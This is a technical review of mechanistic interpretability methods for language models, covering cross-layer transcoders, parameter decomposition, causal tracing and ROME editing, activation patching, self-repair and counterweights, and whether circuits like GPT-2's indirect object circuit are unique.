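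A language model judged 3,319 latents of the masked crosscoder for Gemma-2-2B to represent a shared meaning, compared with 405 for the standard crosscoder. In the other models, the number rose by a factor of 3 to 13. Demou and colleagues caution that the judge does not always reliably separate meaning from grammar. A latent for US states and cities and a digit detector had similar norm coherences (6.7 and 5.8) but different functional coherences (6.9 and 1.0). Reconstruction error was 25% to 50% lower than with standard crosscoders, though per-layer SAEs still had the lowest error for Gemma-2-2B. Each version was trained only once.

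### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step

A crosscoder represents the contents of several layers. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is meant to represent computation as well. Its latents read the residual stream at one layer and help to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} D_{k→ℓ} z_k + c_ℓ

Here z_k holds the latents that read layer k, and D_{k→ℓ} contains the directions in which they write at layer ℓ. If several layers build a feature together, one latent can represent all their contributions, which makes attribution graphs smaller.

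Researchers draw such a graph for a prompt by replacing the MLP blocks with the CLT, holding the attention patterns fixed, and adding an error term for whatever the CLT fails to reconstruct. Shi and colleagues point out that the replacement matches the original exactly on that prompt because the error terms correct every mistake the CLT makes. The exact match is therefore not evidence that the latents are right.

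A toy network shows how they can be wrong even when there is no error to absorb. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) from four inputs, each +1 or −1. Its designers set the weights by hand, so they knew the true steps. The first layer has four neurons:

e₁ = ReLU(a − b − 1),  e₂ = ReLU(b − a − 1)

e₃ = ReLU(c − d − 1),  e₄ = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e₁ or e₂ is 1, and if they are equal both are 0. The other pair does the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron:

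y = ReLU(e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄ − 1)

The sum counts the true XORs, so y is 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream.

A CLT with 32 latents per layer, trained on all 16 possible inputs, reconstructed both layers perfectly without ever activating a latent in the second layer. It used only eight first-layer latents, which acted as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four each detected a false XOR and cancelled the matching intermediate values.

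An attribution graph from this CLT would connect the inputs directly to y. In the real network, y depends entirely on e₁ to e₄, and cutting the connection between the layers breaks the computation. Per-layer transcoders, whose latents can write only to their own layer, also reconstructed everything perfectly, and their second layer read the intermediate values correctly.

### Why sparsity can favour the shortcut

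Suppose a computation has N steps, one per layer, all active on the same inputs. A faithful dictionary needs N active latents on each of those inputs. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can instead activate one early latent with N writing directions. If training limits only the number of active latents, the extra directions don't count toward that limit.

Some penalties also depend on the length of the writing directions, but they usually join a latent's directions for all N layers into one long vector. If each direction has length 1, the joined vector has length √N. For 16 layers, the penalty is then about 4 for the shortcut and 16 for the separate latents. This incentive resembles the one behind absorption, where a specific latent activates in place of a general one.

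A one-step approximation of a deep computation can use many latents and still incur a small penalty if each latent is rarely active. This is because the penalty applies to the latents active on each input, not to the size of the dictionary.

The toy network proves that reconstruction can be perfect even when a step is missing, but it does not cleanly demonstrate this incentive. Latents that copied its five neurons would also reconstruct everything, with an average of 1.25 active (one in the first layer and 0.25 in the second). The lookup table used about two, the level for which the experimenters had tuned the penalty, so the true circuit would have been sparser by a simple count of active latents.

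The experimenters suggested penalising the length of each layer's writing direction separately, which would raise the shortcut's penalty from √N to N. A commenter who had tried this on CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little change in how the active latents were distributed over the layers. Another proposal is to let each latent write only to the next few layers, such as five out of 80. This would rule out long jumps, though a latent could still skip steps within its window.

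### Indirect evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma 2

If CLTs take such shortcuts in language models, their early layers should have disproportionately many active latents. This was the case in GPT-2 Small, where the CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained jointly on the same activations had similar numbers across layers.

In attribution graphs tracing Gemma-2-2B's top prediction on several dozen prompts, all layers contributed to a similar degree when the graphs used per-layer transcoders. With a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), almost the entire contribution came from the first two layers. This comparison is less controlled because the per-layer transcoders and the CLT came from different public releases.

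One prompt led to two different explanations of the same prediction. Gemma predicts "sell" with near certainty in the MIT software licence's phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". The per-layer graph included latents for lists of present-tense verbs and latents for words about selling. The verb latents responded to 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and to none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

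The CLT graph had no counterpart to the verb latents. Its path ran mostly from individual tokens to the answer, as if the model had simply memorised the licence. In the per-layer graph, the model appears to combine general grammar with a small memorised correction.

The steering results support the per-layer account but don't settle the matter. As the edits to Alpaca's attention heads in the first section illustrate, a successful intervention doesn't prove that the model normally uses the component that was changed. The experimenters acknowledge that the CLT's account of this prompt might be correct and that the extra structure might be an artefact of the per-layer transcoders.

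### Correct predictions and correct steps

The toy result prompted a dispute about what faithfulness should mean. One commenter cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions on new inputs, and wanted to see inputs on which the CLT's output differed from the real network's. Such inputs should be easy to find. With a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the real network has e₁ = 2 and y = 1, although c XOR d is false. There is no reason to expect a lookup table fitted to inputs of +1 and −1 to reproduce this.

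The experimenters agreed that the test would be useful but said that faithfulness requires more. Two models might both multiply perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and an explanation of one would be false of the other. Another commenter asked whether the missing step mattered, since a single layer could solve the toy task. The experimenters replied that a CLT is supposed to show how the original model solved it.

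The two positions are closer than they seem if predictions about interventions also count. Repeated addition and the school method give the same answers on ordinary inputs, but they would respond differently if an intermediate result were removed. Likewise, the real toy network can't output "true" once the hand-off is cut, but the CLT's graph contains no such hand-off. This difference may not matter to an auditor who only wants to forecast behaviour on familiar inputs, but it matters to one who wants to know whether a model reasons through a step or has memorised the answer.

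### What activations leave undecided

Crosscoders and CLTs both start from activations, but some researchers object that activations alone can't determine which features a model uses. For example, a model might represent red and blue squares and circles by adding a colour direction to a shape direction for each object. As with the punctuation marks in the previous section, an SAE would tend to learn four latents such as "red square" rather than separate latents for colours and shapes, because then only one has to be active at a time.

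Two networks could be identical up to this layer but differ in the layers that follow. Later layers might read colour and shape separately in one network, but respond only to particular combinations, such as a red square, in the other. Because the activations at this layer are the same in both, any method that examines only these activations must return the same dictionary, which would suit one network and misdescribe the other.

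A similar problem arises if ten neurons together approximate x² and the next layer reads only one weighted sum of them. The other nine dimensions may contain regular patterns that a dictionary would represent, even though the network never uses them. Shi and colleagues report a real case consistent with this. In an ordinary SAE, 593 latents clustered around one high-variance direction, although replacing the model's values along that direction barely changed the output. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output and later activations had only two latents in that cluster.

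In reply, defenders of activation-based methods argue that a different level of description can still be useful. They say the effects of "red square" and "red circle" combine to give the effect of "red", and researchers can intervene afterwards to learn which directions matter. The critics accept that their argument doesn't rule out such work, but an intervention uses information about later computation, which they say the activations lack. Reading more layers may not solve the problem either, because if colour and shape pass through several layers unchanged, a crosscoder's training objective still favours learning "red square".

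### Looking for mechanisms in the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all of a network's weights as one long vector θ and write it as a sum:

θ = Σ_c P_c

Each component P_c has as many entries as the network has weights, so it can include weights from one matrix or several. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons spread across several layers, a single component can contain all the weights involved. Removing that component should change nothing on inputs where the network doesn't use the fact.

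Many different sets of components could sum to θ, so their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), adds two requirements. Few components should be necessary for any one input, and each component should be simple, meaning it involves few layers and few directions within them. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate which components matter, runs the network with only the few that matter most, and adjusts those components until the output matches the original.

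The test of APD on cross-layer features used a network trained to compute xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each of 100 inputs. The network had only 50 neurons, 25 in each of two MLP blocks, and learned to use neurons in both blocks for each function. APD found components that mostly matched individual functions and included the right neurons in both blocks. It made more errors than on a one-layer version, including components that covered two functions at once.

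APD is expensive, because every component is as large as the network. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, therefore split each weight matrix into smaller pieces:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece, or subcomponent, reads one direction v_c and writes one direction u_c. A small trained network predicts the subcomponent's importance g on each input, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and requires the main network's output to stay the same. If g is 0, the output must therefore stay the same whether training removes the subcomponent, halves it or leaves it whole. A penalty on g pushes the method to find as many dispensable subcomponents as possible.

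This method, SPD, recovered the 100 functions of the two-block network. It also succeeded on a three-block version with 102 functions and 51 neurons, which had been too difficult for APD, though the results varied with the random starting point.

These results are weaker evidence of finding cross-layer mechanisms than they first appear. Each SPD subcomponent lies within one matrix, so researchers have to group subcomponents from different layers, and in the toy networks they knew the right groups in advance. Bushnaq and colleagues add that the penalties in both APD and SPD favour mechanisms within single layers. The task also required several layers to contribute to the same function, so it did not test mechanisms in which layers perform distinct steps in sequence.

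### Parameter decomposition in a language model

A third method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), extends the approach to a small but complete language model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied it to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). They split the model's 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were ever important and an average of 205 were important at each token.

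VPD replaces some of SPD's random removals with a search for the most damaging ones, because removing all supposedly unimportant subcomponents at once can hide their effects. If one subcomponent adds a vector and another cancels it, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the output. VPD counts both as important, because the output should stay the same whichever unimportant subcomponents are removed.

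This requirement also discourages feature splitting. A narrow subcomponent that stands in for part of a general mechanism would distort the output whenever training left it switched on in the wrong context. When the researchers increased the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed about the same. In per-layer transcoders and CLTs, the number in use grew with dictionary size.

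The decomposition preserves much of the model's behaviour but loses some accuracy. Keeping only the important subcomponents raised the prediction loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, about what the original model had reached after 8% to 12% of its training. VPD needed fewer active parts than transcoders for a given loss when each method used its standard training objective. This advantage disappeared when the objectives matched, although VPD performed better on tests that differed from its training.

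The clearest example of a mechanism that spans layers comes from the prompt "< u , v", after which the model predicts a closing bracket with probability 0.547. Clustering grouped one subcomponent in layer 1's attention with two in layer 2's attention. All three respond mainly to opening angle brackets. This is a single case, and clustering was used only rarely.

The model also appears to perform a multi-step computation on the same prompt. Attention in layer 1 carries information about the opening bracket to "v". That information helps trigger a search in layer 2 for an earlier opening bracket, which brings more detail about its type. Ablating layer 1's attention outputs at "v" lowered the probability of the closing bracket to 0.015, and ablating layer 2's lowered it to 0.02. However, the evidence for the link between the layers comes from gradients. Removing layer 1's contribution only from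 the input to layer 2's search would test the link more directly.

Another prompt shows how a small explanation can leave out most of a computation. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. When the researchers removed all but six subcomponents, the probability rose to 0.895. But when they searched for a damaging combination of the other subcomponents to leave in, it fell below 0.0005. Under the same search, a graph of 150 subcomponents still gave "her" a probability of 0.443. The small graph promotes "her" but lacks the parts that suppress competing predictions.

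The full decomposition has a similar weakness. After 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, its output was still fairly close to the original, with a divergence of 0.83, but after 160 steps the divergence was 25. Many subcomponents that VPD labels unimportant can therefore still change the output drastically when removed in the right combination. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) say that complete resistance to such removals may not be the right goal, but they don't claim that the present level is enough.

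It is also unclear whether weights divide up this way. Shi and colleagues cite work from Anthropic that questions whether separate mechanisms simply add together in the weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* concedes in a footnote that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist in networks trained on realistic data. Its announcement post nevertheless calls the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". The 67-million-parameter model is limited evidence for that judgement, since even the smallest Gemma 2 model is nearly forty times as large.

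## What ablation and patching show about where a function sits

Ablation and activation patching don't require a learned dictionary. Unlike probes, they provide causal evidence, and people often interpret that evidence as showing where a model stores a fact or performs a task.

### Causal tracing in three runs

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to find out where GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, stores facts. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should end in "Seattle":

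1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, "The Space Needle", which lowers the probability of "Seattle".
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but overwrite the activation at one token and one layer with its saved clean value. The later layers then run as usual.

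The results depend on three probabilities of the right answer:

damage = p(clean) − p(corrupted)

recovery = p(restored) − p(corrupted)

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still uses the procedure. It divides recovery by damage, so 100% means that restoring the activation fully recovered the answer.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues inferred that the MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject at its last token, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP blocks could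 store any fact.

To test this account, they built an editing method called ROME (rank-one model editing). It treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP block as a memory that turns a key k, the pattern of neuron activations for a subject, into a value v that encodes a fact. To insert a new fact, ROME computes

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

where the vector Λ ensures that Ŵk = v, and the matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, keeps the disturbance to other keys small. The edited model gave the new answer in 99.8% of cases on a standard benchmark. This looked like strong support for the traced location.

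### Noising and denoising

Causal tracing copies clean activations into a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. Noising does the reverse and copies corrupted activations into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. The two can give opposite results. Suppose a later component C depends on two earlier ones, A and B:

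| How C depends on A and B | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both | breaks the behaviour | has no effect |
| C needs only one | has no effect | restores the behaviour |

Denoising one place at a time therefore misses joint encodings, and noising one place at a time misses redundant ones.

A component can also be sufficient to restore a behavior without computing all of it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", because its clean value reflects everything the head did. Denoising the head alone does nothing, because the word "Peace" is still corrupted. Noising would identify both the head and the neuron.

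Bahador (2025), in *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning*, patched the final output layer of a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on epilepsy research. The patch recovered 100% of the model's preference for the right definition of an abbreviation, and Bahador concluded that definitional knowledge is localized. But that layer's output is the model's answer, so copying it from the clean run would give full recovery wherever the model stored the definition.

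Every patching result also depends on the pair of prompts used. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" finds components that handle the landmark, but it can't find those that recognise a question about location, because both prompts contain one. The result also depends on the measure. A component that adds 2 to an answer's logit, its score before the model converts scores into probabilities, might raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer to measure the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers.

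### The indirect object task

Much of what researchers know about these problems comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). A model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to continue it with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small does this. The model's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the wrong one, and it was higher in 99.3% of sentences.

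"Interpretability in the Wild" studies how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and traces this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this signal to steer the attention of three name-mover heads away from "John", so that they attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. Two negative name-mover heads lower the score of the name they attend to.

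To look for heads they had missed, Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences containing three different names. This removes the information about who is who but keeps the grammar. The gap between the two names shrank by only 5%. Heads elsewhere now contributed to the right name, and Wang and colleagues called eight of them backup name movers. They suspected the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

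Ablating MLP blocks one at a time can be similarly misleading. Performance stayed good when any one block after the first was ablated, but the model could not do the task when all of them were ablated together.

### Traced locations and successful edits

If tracing locates a fact, an edit should work best where the trace is strongest. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, answered correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at nine layers and used ROME at each of those layers to insert a false answer. They scored an edit by how much of the possible increase it achieved:

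success = (p(after) − p(before)) / (1 − p(before))

where p is the probability of the false answer.

At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

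These figures somewhat overstate the case. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. The 94.7% probably reflects mainly how much worse ROME did at the last layer. The other experiments are stronger evidence. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five problems, including erasing and strengthening a fact. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much of the variance unexplained, but the tracing effect accounted for at most 3.2 percentage points more. The main result also held in GPT-2 XL and on a second set of facts. All of these experiments used short factual statements in English.

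To see why the two can come apart, it helps to write out the inference from a trace to a place of storage:

1. *Restoring an activation brings the answer back.* The experiment measures this directly, for particular prompts and a particular level of noise.
2. *The activation therefore contains the fact.* It may contain only the identity of the subject, from which later layers look up the fact. Restoring all the subject's embeddings would bring back the answer too. Meng and colleagues checked for this by holding the MLP blocks at that token in their corrupted state during the restored run. The lowest layers then lost their effect, while higher layers mostly kept theirs, so the middle MLP blocks do seem to add something.
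3. *The weights at that place produced it.* The residual stream may have carried it from an earlier layer. Restoring only MLP outputs reduces this problem, but researchers usually restore five or ten adjacent layers together, so the result doesn't single out one matrix.
4. *No other weights store the fact.* Denoising can't show this, because either of two copies would restore the answer.
5. *To change the fact, one should edit those weights.* This doesn't follow even if everything before it is true.

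Hase and colleagues suggest that the last failure occurs because an edit can override a fact without changing the weights that store it. Suppose the middle layers add 3 to the logit of "Seattle". An edit to another layer that adds 8 to the logit of "Paris" changes the answer without changing the weights that recall "Seattle". They summarize by saying that many layers could store a fact, "and it happens that some do". They find this surprising because other work had shown that rearranging a transformer's layers can badly damage it, though Meng and colleagues had cited a study that suggested otherwise.

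On this account, tracing may still correctly identify where the model carries information, but where best to intervene is a separate question. If so, a successful edit doesn't confirm where information is stored. ROME's 99.8% success rate then isn't evidence that the fact was in the edited matrix, just as the successful edits to random heads in Alpaca didn't show that those heads stored truthfulness.

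Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a mechanism by which an intervention can create the signal it seems to find. Take a component with two activations. The first is 1 for the Space Needle and −1 for the Eiffel Tower, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 for both, and the model would favour "Seattle" if it were positive. Patching the whole component from the Space Needle prompt into the Eiffel Tower prompt turns (−1, 0) into (1, 0), which changes nothing. Now patch only along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The difference between the two prompts along this direction is √2, so the result is

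(−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

and the model favours "Seattle". The patch has used a difference that the model ignores to activate a pathway that was dormant.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction for the IOI task in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the circuit. They also showed that edits like ROME's are roughly equivalent to patches along one direction, so an edit can succeed whether or not the edited weights store the fact. In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and others disputed that these effects are illusions. A warning sign is an effect that appears when one patches a single direction but disappears when one patches the whole component.

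### Direct effects, total effects and self-repair

The IOI name movers showed that a component can contribute a great deal to an answer even when removing it changes the answer little. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes this with two quantities from causal analysis, the direct effect and the total effect. Apart from a normalising factor, an answer's logit is a sum with one term for each component that writes to the residual stream. A component's direct effect is its own term. The total effect of ablating it is the change in the logit after all later components have recomputed their outputs from the changed inputs.

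Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between them:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the component's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

McGrath and colleagues measured how later layers compensate for an ablated one in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its activations with those from other prompts. In one example, after they ablated the attention block in layer 18, the attention block in layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these two effects together made up for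 about 70% of the drop in that logit. They trained the model without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation for this compensation.

Rushing and Nanda then ablated single heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for Pythia-1B. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes more than compensating for the loss.

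Part of it was arithmetic. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, S. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division by the new value S′ enlarges everything that remains:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

If the right answer's logit is 10 and S/S′ is 1.02, removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 changes the logit to 1.02 × (10 − 0.5) = 9.69. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so the self-repair is 0.19, although no other head or neuron has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that rescaling makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect.

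Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to neurons that partly cancel the output of earlier components. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. The neurons involved changed from prompt to prompt, and Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation.

### Counterweights in the intact model

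In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that most of what looks like repair after an ablation comes from "counterweights", components that already oppose the ablated one in the intact model. Deleting that component also removes their opposition, so a researcher who compares the model only before and after the ablation may think that a backup component has switched on.

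Deletion can't separate the two explanations because it tests only one altered state. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal gradually. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found that one or two neurons in each model, the core, carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. Let a be a core neuron's activation on a statement and m the midpoint between a and its activation on a matching statement with the opposite truth value. The experimenters set the activation to

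m + λ(a − m)

where the dose λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the true/false signal is gone, and −1 when the neuron has the value for the opposite statement. They then measured how much each of 81 later neurons and other directions contributed to the right answer. A spare part should stay at its resting level until the signal falls far enough and only then respond. A counterweight should change steadily with the dose:

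contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is negative for a counterweight. Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. For one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, own was about −1.79 and γ was −1.16. By this formula, the neuron lowers the right answer's score by 2.95 in the intact model and by 1.79 without the signal. In a deletion study, this 1.16 difference would count as repair, even though the neuron never helps the right answer in this range.

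It is less certain that the response is linear than that it is gradual. Lines fitted at three doses explained 65% to 91% of the variance at doses in between, but a quadratic curve did better. Ahmad and colleagues also chose the directions because they were linked to words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion of counterweights is weak evidence about networks in general.

The IOI circuit was a fairer test because Wang and colleagues had chosen its heads years earlier. Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose on two of the three name movers and examined the circuit's ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the rule, all as counterweights, and five of those were supposed backups. A negative name mover had the largest slope, −0.89, compared with a total of about −0.30 for the five backups. This suggests that much of the apparent recovery in 2022 came from a head that stopped suppressing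 the correct name. Rushing and Nanda had already noticed that backup heads move names on ordinary text without any ablation.

Ahmad and colleagues tested one true/false task and IOI, and they don't rule out components that really switch on. They also didn't repeat the experiment on the Chinchilla model, where the attention block in layer 20 seemed to take over.

### Ablations outside the normal range

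The dose scale also shows what standard ablations do to a signal. Replacing a core activation with any value v corresponds to a dose of

λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 6 on the matching false one, so m is 5. Setting the activation to zero gives λ = 5 on the true statement and λ = −5 on the false one. Zero is much further below m than 4 is, so the ablation produces an exaggerated "true" signal in both cases instead of removing the signal.

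Replacing an activation with its average is safer, but not always. The typical dose was close to 0 for both IOI name movers, but for one of them 40% of prompt pairs fell outside the normal range of −1 to 1, compared with 8% for the other. Inserting activations from random prompts of the same task is roughly as likely to reverse the signal as to leave it alone. Beyond the normal range, the later components' responses levelled off, so results there are a poor guide to how the intact model works.

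Rushing and Nanda had similarly warned that ablation can produce combinations of activations that no input would cause. In one head they examined, setting the output to zero could raise the right answer's logit even where the head had been supporting that answer. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for patching models that score other models' answers, includes a similar caution, marking zero ablation as outside the normal distribution by construction.

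### Reading a small effect

The head discussed earlier adds 0.5 to a logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. This could happen because a spare head that can do the same job takes over after the ablation. In that case, the original head contributes the whole 0.5 in the intact model, and the 0.2 understates its role. The same numbers could also arise without another component that can do the job, if a counterweight was subtracting 0.3 in response to the head. The two together were then contributing 0.2, and the ablation measured their joint contribution correctly.

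Halving the head's signal can distinguish a counterweight from a spare head. The counterweight's contribution should shrink from −0.3 to about −0.15, while a spare head with a threshold might still contribute nothing. Holding the normalising factor fixed removes the part of the change caused by rescaling. Both checks work best with matched prompts, which keep the altered activation within the model's normal range.

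Rushing and Nanda are fairly optimistic about identifying which components belong to a circuit. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they tend to stand out even when others compensate heavily for their loss. This fails for components near the cut-off and when compensation is almost complete, as it was for the three name movers.

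## Whether a behaviour has one circuit

Ablation and patching usually test one component at a time. Circuit discovery instead searches for a set of components and connections that can produce a behaviour without the rest of the model. Researchers often call the result "the" circuit for a task, as in "the IOI circuit", which assumes there is only one.

### A search over edges

A circuit discovery method first represents the model as a graph. The nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLP blocks and the output. An edge connects two nodes if the later one reads what the earlier one added to the residual stream. Since every component reads the whole stream, almost every pair of earlier and later components has an edge. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges if we count each head's query, key and value inputs separately. The query and key inputs determine which positions the head attends to,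 and the value input determines what it copies.

A circuit is a subset of these edges. To test it, researchers leave its edges intact and replace the values carried by the other edges with zeros, averages or activations from a corrupted prompt. The methods differ in how they choose the subset. ACDC goes through the edges one by one and removes an edge if doing so changes the output by less than a threshold. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the importance of all edges at once and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Edge Pruning and DiscoGP learn which edges to keep by gradient descent.

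In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) call the underlying assumption the functional anisotropy hypothesis. It holds that a unique or nearly unique subgraph implements each function, and that this subgraph is privileged over all alternatives. They point out that common benchmarks rely on this assumption. Some score a method by how closely its circuit matches a planted one, and others reward the smallest circuit that still performs the task.

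### Two copies and an OR

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* contains a counterexample small enough to check completely. The input X is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Two nodes copy it, and the output is true if either copy is:

A = X,  B = X,  Y = A OR B

The output Y therefore always equals X. The four candidate circuits contain neither node, only A, only B, or both. To test a candidate, we set the nodes outside it to 0.

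With A alone, Y = X OR 0 = X, which is right for every input. The same holds for B alone and for both together. The empty circuit always outputs 0, so it is wrong when X is 1. Three circuits are therefore perfectly faithful, and two of them are minimal. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so there is no basis for choosing between them in a preference for small circuits, or in any other preference that treats the two nodes alike.

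Interventions on single nodes distinguish the candidate circuits. We can force one node to a fixed value and compare the network's output with each circuit's prediction. If the node is outside a circuit, that circuit predicts no effect. The table gives the probability that each prediction is wrong.

| Circuit | No intervention | A set to 0 | A set to 1 | B set to 0 | B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
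| Neither | p | p | 1 | p | 1 |
| A alone | 0 | p | 0 | 0 | 1 − p |
| B alone | 0 | 0 | 1 − p | p | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Setting A to 0 rules out the minimal circuit containing only A, because the network still outputs X through B. Setting A to 1 rules out the one containing only B. That leaves the larger circuit, which contains both. Either copy is enough to predict the network's ordinary output, but predicting its output after damage requires both.

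### Two GPT-2 circuits with 96 edges in common

Chen and colleagues looked for such alternatives in GPT-2 small. They started from DiscoGP, which gives each edge e an adjustable score lₑ and keeps the edge with a probability of roughly σ(lₑ), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The search rewards circuits that answer correctly, have few edges, and leave the rest of the model unable to do the task. Once a first run has found a circuit R, the researchers add a penalty for reusing its edges:

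L_overlap(R) = (1/|E|) Σ_{e∈R} σ(lₑ)

where |E| is the number of edges in the graph.

On the IOI task, this produced two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both preferred the right name in every test sentence. They shared 96 of the 2,351 edges that appeared in either, an overlap of 4.1%. The circuits from two runs without the penalty that differed only in random seed overlapped by 18.5%. On eight other test sets covering grammar and code, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

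The circuits look more similar when we compare their nodes. The two IOI circuits contain 68% and 73% of all nodes, and their nodes overlap by 64.2%. This is modest evidence of shared parts, since random selections of the same sizes would overlap by about 54%.

The two circuits are not independent copies, as A and B are in the OR network, where B still works if we delete A. When Chen and colleagues deleted the first circuit's edges from GPT-2, 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges were still in place, yet accuracy fell to 46.2%, slightly below chance for a choice between two names. Either the second circuit depends on some of the 96 edges it shares with the first, or the other edges left in the model interfere with it.

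### A core of three edges

Chen and colleagues then ran the penalised search 20 times on the IOI task. The circuits had 929 edges on average, and only 11 edges appeared in all of them. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the runs do not converge on a common core.

Chance would produce none of the 11 shared edges, since the probability of a given edge appearing in all 20 random circuits of this size is below one in 10³⁰. The edges also recurred even though the search penalised reuse, and a circuit of these edges alone gave the right name the higher score more than 90% of the time. These results suggest that the circuits share a common core, though a small one.

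An exhaustive search within the 11 edges found three that reach 86.7% accuracy on their own. They form a chain from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. The chain has no edge to the head's query or key input, so the head's attention cannot depend on the names and is presumably spread evenly. In the 2022 study of IOI, Wang and colleagues identified this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the scores of names it attends to. John occurs twice in the example sentence and Mary once, so even attention would lower John's score more. If this explanation is right, the three-edge circuit gets the answer by counting names. The intact model also uses attention that depends on the names, so a circuit can be accurate on a task without working as the model does.

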